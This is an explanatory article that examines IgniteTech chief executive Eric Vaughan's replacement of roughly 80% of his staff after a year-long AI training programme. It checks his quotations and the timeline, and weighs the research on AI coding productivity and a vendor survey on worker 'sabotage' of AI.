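# IgniteTech's replacement of 80% of its staff over AI, and its chief executive's defence of it

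## What Eric Vaughan said, and what kind of company he runs

In June 2026 Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the business-software company IgniteTech, spoke about replacing most of his staff at Fortune Brainstorm Tech, a technology conference in Aspen, Colorado. In 2023 he had told everyone at the company to learn to work with generative AI, software that writes text and computer code on request. By early 2024 about 80% of them had left and he was hiring replacements. In Aspen he regretted spending a year on training first, but did not apologise for replacing the staff.

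Stoller (2026) reported the remarks in *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance*, for Fortune, the magazine that runs the conference. Vaughan said that the company had put 20% of its payroll, one day a week for a quarter, into getting people to learn AI, and that some still told him they would not do it. "So we had to replace them," he said, and given the choice again, "I would have started with that first." (One working day in five for one quarter comes to about 5% of a year's payroll.) He also doubted that any amount of training helps when a team does not believe in the mission. The article also gives the view of China Widener, a vice chair at the consultancy Deloitte, that the trouble lies in unlearning old habits.

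No recording or transcript of the remarks seems to be public. IgniteTech's press release *Eric Vaughan to Join Fortune Brainstorm Tech 2026 Panel* (2026) announced him for a breakfast panel on 10 June, "How to Rebuild Society for an Intelligent Age", with executives from Grindr, Napster and other companies. Fortune's *Brainstorm Tech 2026* (2026), the event's video library, lists 32 recordings, none under that title. One recording has a similar name, *Rebuilding the Workforce for an Intelligent Age* (2026), but its listed speakers are Stoller, Widener and two others. Herrera's *The real hurdle to enterprise AI isn't fixing productivity KPIs* (2026), a write-up of that discussion, does not mention Vaughan. Stoller does not say in which session Vaughan spoke. The evidence for the June remarks is therefore three quoted sentences, without the question that prompted them.

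Many people will know the episode from a different quotation, "Would I do it again? Absolutely." IBTimes UK's *Tech CEO Replaced 80% of Staff After Workers Refused to Embrace AI* put it in the headline and placed it at the conference, but it is not in Stoller's report. People Matters, an Indian human resources publication, had the same words online by May, before the conference, and credited them to an earlier interview with Fortune. The versions of that interview now on Fortune's site don't contain the quotation, only the reporter's line "Would he do it again? He doesn't hesitate", followed by a paraphrase. Most likely somebody turned the paraphrase into direct speech, and a later writer moved it to Aspen. The quotation fairly reflects Vaughan's view, but the wording may well not be his.

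### How his position moved

*This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff* (Lichtenberg, 2025), an interview with Vaughan published in August 2025, made the episode widely known. Vaughan said then that he had set out to retrain everybody. He had offered the training as a "gift", found that "changing minds was harder than adding skills", and replaced people when persuasion failed. He said he would do it again, because he preferred months of pain to a slow drift into irrelevance. But he said of replacing four fifths of a workforce, "I do not recommend that at all," and added that IgniteTech had never set out to do it.

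By the autumn he had begun to regret the delay. In an episode of Forum3's podcast *AI First with Adam and Andy* released on 5 November 2025, one of the hosts asked Vaughan what his biggest mistake had been. He answered that it was trying to change so many hearts and minds. "A year's too long to try to change minds," he said. He then took back the word "mistake", since he had wanted his people to come along, but said he still would not do it that way again. When the host asked whether he would shorten the whole process, he said yes. Vaughan had therefore held the regret for at least seven months when Stoller reported it in June.

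The hosts of AI First with Adam and Andy also asked Vaughan whether other chief executives should follow his lead. He said they should commit fully from the start, lead the change themselves instead of handing it to the technical team, and invite anyone who did not want to take part to leave. He did not repeat his August warning or tell anyone to aim for 80%.

The warning appeared again the following January, when Lichtenberg (2026), in a reissue of *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff*, added a new statement from Vaughan. But the warning was reprinted from August, so it is weak evidence of what he thought by then. The new statement was about pace: "We're just not getting run over from behind yet."

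In March The Washington Times (2026) quoted Vaughan in a story about companies that had replaced workers with AI and then quietly hired some of them back. He said AI was "more than up to the task" and blamed the companies: "They skipped the hard part." The quotation ends before he explains what the hard part is. Judging by his other statements, he probably meant changing the culture and, where that failed, replacing the people.

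Vaughan does not withdraw his advice to others in any of these later remarks. He can wish he had acted sooner and still think most companies should not try it. But the June version fits poorly with his original defence of the dismissals, that the company had paid for a year of training and people had turned it down. If a company replaces people first, nobody has turned down training yet, and the company needs another way to tell who will adapt.

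On the podcast, Vaughan had suggested that a company should find out early who is "with me and who's not" by testing, interviewing, measuring aptitude or some mix of these. When he spoke in Aspen of starting "with that", he may have meant sorting the staff quickly in this way and replacing those who fail, but the quotation is too short to be sure. Whatever he meant, an earlier decision might have lost some employees who, by his own account, were at risk at the end of the training year but managed to meet the standard. He did not mention this drawback in the remarks Stoller quotes.

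### The company

IgniteTech sells enterprise software, which organisations license to run parts of their business. It is a private company in Austin, Texas, owned by ESW Capital, an investment firm in the same city. Its staff work remotely from many countries, and it grows largely by buying older products from other firms. According to IgniteTech's website, ESW's acquisitions team buys software companies, often ones that are losing money, and hands them to units such as IgniteTech to run. The deals are all cash and often close within 45 days. Unlike a private-equity fund, ESW does not buy companies to resell them, and it promises to keep a product going for as long as one customer needs it.

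A business like that depends mainly on customers who already have the software. IgniteTech's *Turning the enterprise software industry on its head* puts their number at more than 1,500 and includes a message from Vaughan that says, "Our current customers are our only focus". Turning to AI was a bigger change for IgniteTech than it would have been for a young software firm, because a company used to maintaining old products had to build new ones from scratch. It has since gone further, and in a November 2026 press release under its legal name, Ignite Enterprise Software Solutions, LLC, it advertises AI-run software development for large customers (IgniteTech, 2026).

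Vaughan's background is in acquisitions. His biography on IgniteTech's website lists more than 30 years in the technology industry and more than 50 mergers, purchases and sales of companies. He said on AI First with Adam and Andy that he also runs two sister companies, GFI Software and Khoros. GFI Software sells to small and medium-sized businesses through partners. Khoros, which IgniteTech bought in 2025, makes the software behind online customer forums such as Apple's and Lego's, and tools for handling a brand's social media traffic.

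Vaughan gave only ranges for the companies' size. IgniteTech and GFI together had revenue between $100 million and $1 billion a year before the purchase, and Khoros was in the same range. Asked about the number of employees, he said "we're in the hundreds".

### Replaced by people, not by software

The word "replaced" has caused much confusion about what happened. Suppose 80 people leave a company of 100. If the company hires 80 others to do the work, it has had turnover and still has 100 staff. If it hires nobody and the remaining 20 share whatever work still needs doing, it has cut jobs. If it uses software to do the work of the 80, it has automated their jobs. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the case as evidence of what AI can do, though it may not matter much to the people who left.

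Vaughan describes staff turnover. He told the podcast's hosts that the company went on a "massive, aggressive hiring spree" as the old staff left, and that its headcount in late 2025 was "marginally the same" as a year before. According to the early-2026 statement that Lichtenberg reported, headcount was growing and the company was recruiting in every function from marketing to engineering.

Several news outlets reported the story differently. LatestLY (2025) reported two days after the Fortune interview that IgniteTech had replaced hundreds of employees "with artificial intelligence", leaving a fifth of the workforce. In *No Regrets*, Ofonagoro (2026) wrote for the technology site TechRepublic that Vaughan thought AI had removed the need for a large workforce, and that he had reduced staff "to the bare minimum". Both drew on Lichtenberg's interview, which describes a massive recruiting effort.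 Fortune's headline, that Vaughan laid off nearly 80% of his staff, probably contributed to the mistake, because most American readers take a layoff to mean that the job is eliminated too. Vaughan complained on the podcast that the title "made it sound wicked", though he thought the article was good and praised Fortune for checking its facts.

So the case does not show that AI can do four fifths of the work at a software company. Vaughan says that none of his programmers type out code any more and that they direct coding tools instead. AI has changed the tasks in their job, but the company still employs people to do it.

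It is harder to say how the number of staff changed. On the podcast, Vaughan compared headcount in late 2025 with a year earlier, but Lichtenberg dates the departures to 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, before that comparison begins. There is no public figure for headcount before the change to compare with the figure just after it. The company could have hired somewhat fewer people than it lost, which would make the change partly a job cut. The evidence that it replaced everyone who left is Vaughan's own description.

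According to Lichtenberg, Fortune reviewed headcount figures that supported the statement that IgniteTech replaced nearly 80% of its staff within a year, but Lichtenberg does not describe the figures further. The company would say only that "hundreds" of people were involved. If that means at least 200, and 200 was 80%, the staff originally numbered at least 250, which fits what Vaughan said later but does not narrow the number much. The percentage may also cover GFI's staff, since Vaughan spoke on the podcast of a year of investment "across our companies".

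The outside check concerns the size of the turnover, not the reasons for it. Vaughan himself gave the best evidence against Stoller's report that he laid off roughly 80% of his employees because they refused to embrace AI. When the hosts of AI First with Adam and Andy asked how many people had refused, he said he did not know the number but thought it was under 20%, "maybe even as low as 10%". He said the others who left had made too little effort or ranked too low on proficiency.

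## How a year of AI training ended in the departure of 80% of the staff

Vaughan estimated that most of the people who left IgniteTech had fallen short in its AI training programme rather than refused to use AI. The programme ran from early 2023 into the spring of 2024. It began with prizes and free courses, and by the end the company was ranking its staff against one another.

### What the company asked people to do

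Vaughan gave his most detailed account of the programme while it was still running, in an interview with the AI newsletter Ben's Bites titled *How IgniteTech is using AI to change its business*. The interview is undated, but Vaughan refers to 2023 as last year and AI Mondays are under way, so it comes from early 2024.

He had opened, he said, with a picture of a gift, shown at a meeting of the whole company in the second quarter of 2023. The gift was time, education, money and support to learn something that would make people far better at their jobs. (The company's own timeline, IgniteTech's *The question isn't whether AI will transform your industry*, puts the meeting in the first quarter.)

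A month-long challenge followed. Everyone got $200 and a paid ChatGPT account, and posted the articles they read, the products they tried and the prompts they wrote to a shared channel. The company scored each person's participation and sorted the scores into green, yellow and red. Top scorers won $2,500. Anyone in red, which Vaughan called the basement, would have to leave, because "to be in the basement, you will have not tried." Taking part was therefore a condition of employment almost from the start. When Vaughan described this stage on AI First with Adam and Andy in late 2025, he mentioned "giving points for just trying" but left out the red band.

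IgniteTech says that in the third quarter it paid for tuition and for the professional versions of AI tools, and brought in industry figures to teach. On 7 September 2023, while staff were still learning the technology, the company announced that it would add AI features across its entire range of software.

The self-assessment came in December, after three quarters. Staff had to show their prompts and give examples of what they could do. Vaughan recalled on the podcast that the company asked which custom versions of ChatGPT they had built and which models they could use well, and wanted to see some of their recent chats.

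More than half of the staff turned out to be using only very basic methods. Vaughan put part of this down to the company, which had been handing out assignments before teaching people how to do them. He told Ben's Bites that you can't ask people to build a house "until you teach them what a hammer is", and admitted, "We were doing that." This complicates the account that Stoller reported in June 2026, in which people refused AI despite a year of training. Courses were available during 2023, but the company concluded in December that many people still lacked the basics.

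AI Mondays were meant to fix that. On Mondays in the first quarter of 2024, staff could only work on AI projects or learn about AI. They could not see customers, join video calls or go to trade shows, except in customer emergencies. Each person had $1,000 to spend on learning. On the podcast, Vaughan gave the same figure as the limit for buying tools. To write a curriculum, the company hired a vice president who had spent ten years on machine learning at Ericsson, the telecoms-equipment maker.

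Much of the curriculum was about prompts, the instructions that people type into a language model. Staff learned to draft long prompts in a separate document instead of the small input box, and to specify the background, aim, style, tone, audience and format of the answer. They tried the same prompt on several models. In another exercise, each member of a group did the same assignment alone, then the group compared prompts and improved the best one.

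Staff also took at least one surprise test, with a limit of 75 minutes. They could invent AI features for the products of a company they had never heard of, or imagine that IgniteTech had just bought that company and plan how to restructure its human resources. "I got some beautiful answers," said Vaughan, who later said that only a fifth of the workforce had remained. Some people had gone beyond the task and had the software write press releases for their new features.

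### What AI Mondays cost

The 20% of payroll that Vaughan usually gives as the cost applies to only one quarter. A quarter has 13 weeks, so AI Mondays took up at most 13 working days per person, and probably 12 or fewer because the first Monday of 2024 was New Year's Day. Lichtenberg mentioned the 20% without the period, so a reader could easily take it for a fifth of a year's pay, which is four times as much.

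Suppose a company employs 100 people at $100,000 each. IgniteTech does not publish its pay, so these are only round numbers. The payroll is $10 million a year, or $2.5 million a quarter. The Mondays account for a fifth of the quarterly payroll, which is $500,000, or $5,000 a person. The learning allowance of $1,000 each adds another $100,000.

Most of this was not extra spending, since the company would have paid the salaries anyway. It gave up the work that staff would have done on Mondays, though it did not plan to lose much of it. Vaughan told Ben's Bites that staff now had four days for what they used to do in five, "by design", and that they should manage by leaning on AI. The company lost nothing if this worked, but otherwise staff had to delay work or do it in their own time. A support engineer with a long queue of customers probably found this harder than somebody whose deadlines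 could move.

Even so, 12 or 13 paid days is a lot of training, and it supports Vaughan's claim that the company invested in its people. But it is much less than "a year of training" suggests. Vaughan also promised time for learning during 2023, but has not said how many hours people got.

### The people who left

On the podcast, Vaughan described three rounds of departures. Some people declared that they would not use AI, and the company told them they had to leave. Others said they were trying, but their self-assessments showed that they had done little. The rest had made an effort but still ranked low, and the company replaced them with people it thought were better, which Vaughan calls top-grading.

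He put a number only on the open refusers: less than 20%, and perhaps as low as 10%. One of the hosts had asked what percentage of people refused, which most naturally means a percentage of all the staff. But Vaughan may have been thinking only of those who left. For a company of 100 people that lost 80, the possibilities are these:

| Reading of the estimate | Refusers | Others who left | Refusers as a share of the 80 |
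|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all staff | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| 10% of all staff | 10 | 70 | 12.5% |
| 20% of those who left | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| 10% of those who left | 8 | 72 | 10% |

On any of these readings at least 60 of the 80, or three in four, left for some other reason.

Vaughan acknowledged that he was guessing. But for the popular version to be right, he would have to be wrong by a factor of four or more about something he had lived through and often talked about. He also had no motive to understate open refusal, because it is the most defensible reason for replacing somebody.

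Press coverage and Vaughan himself have both helped reduce the story to "80% refused". Fortune's original headline said that Vaughan laid people off "because they refused to adopt AI fast enough", a phrase that could cover people who were learning slowly. Stoller's version, ten months later, left out "fast enough". IBTimes UK's headline said that workers had refused, but its article said that only "some employees" openly rejected the strategy. In the remarks that Stoller quotes, the only leavers Vaughan mentions are those who refused.

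The headline can be read more generously by counting the second round as refusers too. Adam Brotman, one of the podcast's hosts, suggested that people who only pretend to try are almost refusing quietly. Including them would raise the refusers' share by an amount that nobody has published. The third round is harder to include, because someone who spends a quarter's Mondays learning to use AI and then ranks low has not refused. Vaughan also said that the company wanted those people to succeed and that some of them did.

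Vaughan's account also leaves out people who would have left anyway to take another job, retire or look after a relative. He agreed when the host called the 80% "turnover", which normally includes everyone who leaves. If 10 in every 100 employees would have left anyway, the programme would account for 70 departures rather than 80. Other people may have quit because of the programme before the company could rank them. Vaughan said that those who made little effort "self selected themselves out", which could mean that they resigned or that the company dismissed them for what they had written in their self-assessments.

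It is not certain which workforce the 80% refers to. IgniteTech (2023) said in a press release that Jive, a product for companies' internal communication, had joined its portfolio in May 2023. By the company's own dating, the programme had already begun. The 80% may or may not include any employees who came with Jive and then left, or replacements who did not last. If 80 people left a company of 100 but ten of them were new hires, turnover would be 80%, yet 30 of the original staff would remain.

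### How a ranking produces leavers

Stack ranking means putting all staff in order from best to worst. If ten employees score from 41 to 50 on a test of AI skills, and all then study hard and gain 30 points, the scores run from 71 to 80 and the same two people are still the bottom fifth. An employer that replaces the lowest group whatever its score will always have people to replace, even if all its staff are AI enthusiasts, so an employee's departure is not evidence of their attitude.

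When Vaughan discussed top-grading with Ben's Bites, he seems to have had in mind a fixed standard for each role, which everyone could pass. The company would help people below that standard reach it, and replace them if they did not. "It is 100% our goal to not replace anybody," he said, and he described the level he wanted as a base level, not an expert's.

Vaughan's account on the podcast mixes ranking staff with holding them to a fixed standard. Before AI Mondays began, the company told all staff that it had ranked them using their self-assessments and that those in the bottom section were at risk of replacement. But Vaughan said that some of these people "were able to clear that bar". Perhaps the company used the ranking to decide who had to prove themselves and a fixed standard to decide who stayed. That would be fairer than replacing the bottom group automatically.

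Top-grading also compares an employee with the person the company could hire instead. Vaughan said that the replacement would already have "had this mentality". A company that recruits worldwide for people who are keen on AI can nearly always find someone better at it than an employee who started a year ago. This standard is likely to be well above a base level, and it rises as better candidates appear.

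The company appears to have cut much deeper than "the bottom section" implies. In the earlier example of 100 employees, Vaughan's estimate allows at most 20 refusers. If there were 20, and another 20 people made little effort, 40 of the 60 who tried would have to leave to reach 80 departures. If 40 people made little effort, half of the 40 who tried would have to leave, and if 50 did, a third of the 30 who tried would. With fewer refusers, these proportions would be higher.

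General Electric made this kind of ranking famous under its chief executive Jack Welch, who wanted managers to remove roughly the lowest tenth each year. That rule would remove eight of the 80 people left after the refusers. Even if the company refilled those posts each time and then removed only people from the old team, it would need about eight rounds to bring the original staff down to 20. So either a very large part of IgniteTech's staff had hardly tried, or the company replaced most of those who had, or a lot of people left of their own accord. It is unclear from Vaughan's accounts which of these happened. The December result put more than half the staff at a very basic level, so it is plausible that management came to see the typical employee, not just the weakest, as below standard.

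The ranking also relied on what people said about themselves. The company asked for evidence, which limits boasting, but a modest person who gave a few plain examples would still rank lower than a confident one with the same skills. It is unclear whether people knew in December that their answers would put their jobs at risk. On the podcast, Vaughan said the company told them about the ranking as they entered the next quarter. IgniteTech describes the same exercise as each person setting their own goals for growth in 2024. People who thought they were planning their year had good reason to be frank about what they could not yet do.

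Vaughan said on the podcast that the last round was about aptitude and proficiency. But according to Ben's Bites, the training was mostly about mindset rather than skills, and on its own timeline the company calls belief the "key metric" for the team it built afterwards. Belief is harder to assess than skill, which can be tested in 75 minutes. An employer has to guess at belief from what people do, and someone who is struggling can look a lot like someone who doesn't care.

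### When it happened

Published accounts date the replacements differently. Lichtenberg wrote that the company replaced nearly 80% of its staff within a year, in a process that ran through 2023 and into the first quarter of 2024. TechTarget's *AI transformation is inevitable but requires change management* reported that Vaughan, at a conference in Florida in February 2026, dated the 80% figure to the end of the first year of the company's commitment to AI. On the podcast, he said that 2024 was the year "when all of this was culminating", with people leaving and arriving at the same time. IBTimes UK reported that the replacements were spread over two years.

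The last round of departures came after AI Mondays, which filled the first quarter of 2024, so those people are very unlikely to have left before the end of March. IgniteTech's account that it built the new team in the second quarter is consistent with this. Some of the rebuilding had started earlier. Khoros' *Thibault Bridel-Bertomeu*, a biography of the man who became chief AI officer, gives February 2024 as the date he joined, when the old staff were still attending AI Mondays.

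The departures probably began in mid-2023, after the scored challenge, and continued until mid-2024 or a little later. They would then have lasted about a year but spanned two calendar years, which may be all that IBTimes UK meant. Lichtenberg's end date would be a few months too early. If that date is right, most of the 80% had left or were leaving when Vaughan told Ben's Bites that the company's goal was to replace nobody, and the company had already failed to meet that goal.

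The training and the departures overlapped. Vaughan had warned the red group that they would have to leave after a challenge held in 2023, and he told Lichtenberg that the company said goodbye to the flat refusers "in those early days". Some of them had probably gone before the first AI Monday, so they cannot have turned down that part of the training. The usual account is that the company trained everyone for a year, found that it had not worked and then replaced people. Vaughan said something similar on the podcast, where the company looked at its team and made changes at the end of the 12 months. When he said in June 2026 that he should have started with the replacements, he was regretting a delay that applied mainly to people who had not refused.

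### The charge of sabotage

Several news stories allege sabotage as well as refusal. Wilkins, in an article for the technology site Futurism, wrote that Vaughan had bragged about replacing most of his workforce after they "sabotaged" his AI initiative. The word seems to come from Lichtenberg's article, which blames the failure of the training on "mass resistance, even sabotage". That phrase is Lichtenberg's own, and the article doesn't support it with a quotation from Vaughan or an example.

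Lichtenberg then cites a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses. One in three workers surveyed, all at other companies, said they had "actively sabotaged" their employer's AI plans, rising to 41% among millennials and Generation Z. The examples given of sabotage include producing bad work on purpose, but also refusing to use the tools and avoiding the training. By that standard everyone at IgniteTech who refused was a saboteur, so the term adds nothing to what Vaughan had already said.

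He came closest to making the charge himself in the Florida talk. TechTarget quotes him as saying that nobody should have to run a team with people doing "everything from failing to participate to subverting the mission". He gave no example of subversion, and nobody at IgniteTech has publicly described a damaged system, a faked result or a spoiled project. The closest example on record is the group who said they were trying when they weren't, which most people would call slacking rather than subversion.

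### What the company said at the time, and what former staff say

IgniteTech said little in public about the departures while they were happening. In a blog post from about March 2024, it called its people "our greatest asset" and said that a knowledge of AI was "expected". The post described AI Mondays, the learning allowance and an online hub where staff could share what they had made. It listed keeping talented people among the programme's benefits, but did not mention the ranking, or that anyone had left or might have to. Vaughan was open about the threat, however, and explained it to Ben's Bites at about the same time.

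The next month IgniteTech (2024) announced that it had added AI assistants to 12 of its leading products. Vaughan credited "our journey of transforming our team into an AI-first workforce". By then, transforming the team could have meant either retraining it or replacing it.

These announcements also suggest that some of the old technical staff were building AI into the products, although Vaughan says that technical staff resisted it more than anybody. The company released an AI assistant for Jive only two months after taking over the product, in the summer of 2023, and it shipped the 12 assistants in April 2024, at the start of the quarter in which it says it built its new team. Unless outside contractors did the work, people who were there before the rebuilding must have done a good part of it.

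No first-hand account by anyone who left in 2023 or 2024 seems to be public. The closest substitute is Glassdoor's *IgniteTech reviews*, where employees rate the company anonymously. It scores 4.1 out of 5 from 97 reviews, slightly above its industry's average of 3.9, and 83% approve of Vaughan. A reviewer in June 2026 praised the flexible hours, the pay and the freedom to use the best AI models without worrying about the cost, but complained that colleagues who don't deal with clients sometimes fail to take responsibility, which leaves client-facing staff in a difficult position.

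These scores are decent, and they are evidence against the idea that IgniteTech is simply a miserable place to work. They are much weaker evidence about the programme, because most of the present staff arrived after it and the company chose them because they liked AI. The staff who left are the ones who could say whether they had a fair chance to learn, or whether they knew in December what the self-assessment was for.

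## Why technical staff objected most

Vaughan expected his programmers to be the most enthusiastic about AI, but they resisted it more than anyone else in the company. He told Lichtenberg that technical staff kept pointing out what AI couldn't do, while marketing and sales staff were eager to use it. He does not seem to have given figures by department, so the comparison is only his impression.

On AI First with Adam and Andy, Vaughan acted out his arguments with engineers. An engineer would tell him that the AI "doesn't know the code like I do", or that it couldn't write code as well as someone who had worked on the same program for 15 years. Vaughan would reply that "it completely does". Other engineers made no claim about AI and just wanted to keep writing code. Vaughan is the only source for these remarks, and in his telling the engineers were wrong.

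A programmer who likes writing code may dislike a job directing a coding tool, however good the tool is, and no experiment can refute that preference. Vaughan said that he had asked the coders at a recent all-staff meeting whether they missed writing code, and that all of them said no. But most of those who would have missed it had probably left by then, and those who remained were answering their chief executive in front of their colleagues.

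The claim that AI didn't know the code can be checked, and it could have been true in 2023 but false two years later. Even an engineer who was right about 2023 might have been unwise to refuse to learn.

### What the tools could do in 2023

The best evidence available when the programme began was *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, February 2023), which tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. In May and June 2022 the researchers recruited 95 freelance programmers and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. All of them had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that passed 12 automatic tests, and they earned more for finishing faster. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took.

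This is a big effect, though the plausible range runs from 21% to 89%. But the task was very unlike an IgniteTech engineer's work. The freelancers started from a template and wrote a small program that nobody would have to maintain. Less experienced freelancers seemed to gain most. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The paper acknowledges that it did not study large shared projects or code quality. An engineer who read it in 2023 would have been right to say that it proved little about a 15-year-old product.

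The gains were smaller in ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, which began between September 2022 and autumn 2023. The companies randomly chose which of the 4,867 developers got Copilot first. Those who used it completed about 26% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to check. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

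Microsoft also supplied data on length of service. Its newer developers increased their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and its longer-serving ones by only 8% to 13%. The difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the engineers' objection. The cutoff between the two groups was somewhere between two and four years, so a person with 15 years on the same code would be well within the longer-serving group. Nobody at IgniteTech could have known these results at the time, because the data run to April 2024.

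Cui and colleagues also found that only 8.5% of those invited to use Copilot at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks. Across the three companies, 30% to 40% of developers never tried it, although Accenture offered training and asked managers to encourage their teams. Ignoring an optional tool is much milder than defying an instruction. Still, if a third of programmers at large technology companies never tried Copilot, it is not surprising that fewer than a fifth at IgniteTech, by Vaughan's estimate, refused AI outright.

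### Experienced programmers and old code

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of the engineers' objection. It was run by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR paid 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and typically had more than a million lines of code. METR randomly chose the tasks on which programmers could use AI.

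The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

The slowdown was greater on tasks that the programmers knew well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they reported that it made no use of the unwritten knowledge that people pick up by working on a project. Vaughan's engineers had told him nearly the same thing. The trial used tools from February to June 2025, which were much better than those of 2023, so the engineers were probably right at the time about old code that they knew well.

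The trial was small, and the true slowdown could have been from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. Fewer than half of the programmers had used the main tool, a code editor called Cursor, before the trial, but the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

The programmers also overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work themselves. If the effect is that hard to judge, neither an engineer's doubts nor a chief executive's confidence is strong evidence without measurement, and Vaughan has not described a comparison of this kind at IgniteTech.

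Suppose a veteran can fix a fault in two hours alone and in two hours 24 minutes with AI, while a newcomer needs six hours alone and three with AI. These numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern. If the company replaces the veteran with the newcomer, it will see AI halve repair times, but repairs will still take longer than they did before the swap. The new team's enthusiasm for AI would be sincere, but it would be weak evidence that the old team's doubts were mistaken.

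### How fast the tools improved

In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less (METR, 2026). Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks they are too low, because some of the programmers who valued AI most would not join a study that made them do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off taking part.

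This was less than two years after IgniteTech parted with engineers who would not work with AI.

Larger studies at Microsoft also found gains. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed engineers who began using coding agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own, in January 2026. Over four months these engineers completed about 24% more pull requests than the researchers would have expected without the agents, and the gain showed no clear sign of fading. The engineers already had Copilot, so this came on top of whatever they had gained from it. Copilot experiments three years earlier had found a 26% gain. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compared the output of 16,223 engineers from week to week. For the same amount of coding time, they completed 40.5% more pull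 requests in their heaviest Copilot weeks than in weeks without it. Neither study assigned the tools at random, and all the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells these tools.

By late 2026 models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The research group Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and found a small but growing share of days on which a single contributor produced what would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, if the code is as good and as concise as before. He points out that research output needn't rise as much as code, since coding is only part of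 the job.

People's own estimates are still hard to trust. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the typical respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Vaughan was therefore right about where the technology was heading. For experienced people working on old code, he was about two years early.

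### Whether it was reasonable to refuse

An engineer who thought the tools were poor could still learn to use them. Learning took about a dozen paid Mondays and some effort in between, while engineers who refused lost their jobs. Even a modest chance that the tools would improve made learning worthwhile, and the first Copilot experiment had already given grounds to see such a chance. So even if AI didn't know the code, that was a weak reason to refuse the training. Disliking the new job was a better reason. Someone who loves writing code might sensibly prefer to do it elsewhere, and Vaughan said of the refusers that "they certainly have that prerogative".

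It is harder to judge the case of an engineer who did the training, tried the tools properly and reported that they slowed down work on the product. A software company should want to know that. But IgniteTech wanted staff to believe in AI, and Vaughan said of the engineer with 15 years in the code, "That's the problem." Such a report could easily have looked like a bad attitude. It is not known whether one ever lowered anybody's ranking.

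The studies at Microsoft suggest that better tools can change minds, though Vaughan concluded from the year of training that "You can't make people believe." By the end of the experiment that began in 2022, 72% of longer-serving developers had taken up Copilot, compared with 82% of newer ones. In early 2026, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that length of service hardly affected who tried GitHub's new coding agent, and that senior engineers were slightly more likely to try it than mid-level ones. The products differ, so this is only suggestive, but the veterans' reluctance seems to have had a lot to do with how little the early tools did for them.

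Colleagues seem to matter more than seniority. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that an engineer's odds of trying the agent were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager were already using it. If the engineer's own manager used it, the odds were 82% higher. Similar people tend to work together, so influence may not explain all of this. Still, sceptical engineers at IgniteTech might have paid more attention to a respected colleague's results than to a chief executive's presentations.

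### The survey behind the sabotage figures

The Writer survey that Lichtenberg cited, in which one in three workers admitted to sabotage, is not evidence about engineers, because it included none. For the survey, published as *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence questioned 800 executives and 800 other employees in the United States in December 2024. The employees had to work in finance, human resources, law, customer support, or sales and marketing, the two departments that Vaughan found so keen on AI. They also had to be using generative AI at work already, which ruled out anyone who had refused it altogether.

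The most common form of "sabotage", admitted by 27%, was entering company information into an AI tool that the employer had not approved. Twenty per cent used tools that their employer didn't permit, and 16% knew of a security leak involving AI and had not reported it. Employers have good reason to worry about this behaviour, but an employee who pastes company data into a forbidden chatbot is hardly resisting AI. About one in ten admitted to acts closer to the usual meaning of sabotage, such as deliberately producing poor work, tampering with performance figures to make AI look bad, or refusing the tools or the training. If that figure covers all of these acts, as the wording suggests, the share working against AI was nearer 10% than a third.

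Writer's report advises employers to buy better tools and choose better suppliers, and advertises that employees who use Writer are nearly twice as likely to champion AI. The numbers may be accurate, but Writer sells AI software and so benefits from a broad definition of the problem.

For the 2026 edition, Writer surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 executives in the United States and Europe between December 2025 and January 2026. It found that 29% of employees, including 44% of Generation Z employees, admitted to sabotage. The survey had the same weaknesses as before, because all the employees used AI and using unapproved tools counted as sabotage. Fortune (2026) nevertheless reported that a significant share of workers were "actively trying to sabotage" their company's adoption of AI.

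### Competing explanations

In the 2025 survey, Writer asked those who admitted to sabotage why they did it. A third said AI diminished their value or creativity. Fear of losing their job, security problems and low-quality tools each got 28%, and 22% blamed a badly executed strategy. Only 17% said they didn't like change. Kevin Chung, Writer's chief strategy officer, told Lichtenberg that the cause was frustration with tools that don't work, not fear of the technology. His company's figures don't support this, since worries about jobs and personal worth were at least as common as complaints about the tools.

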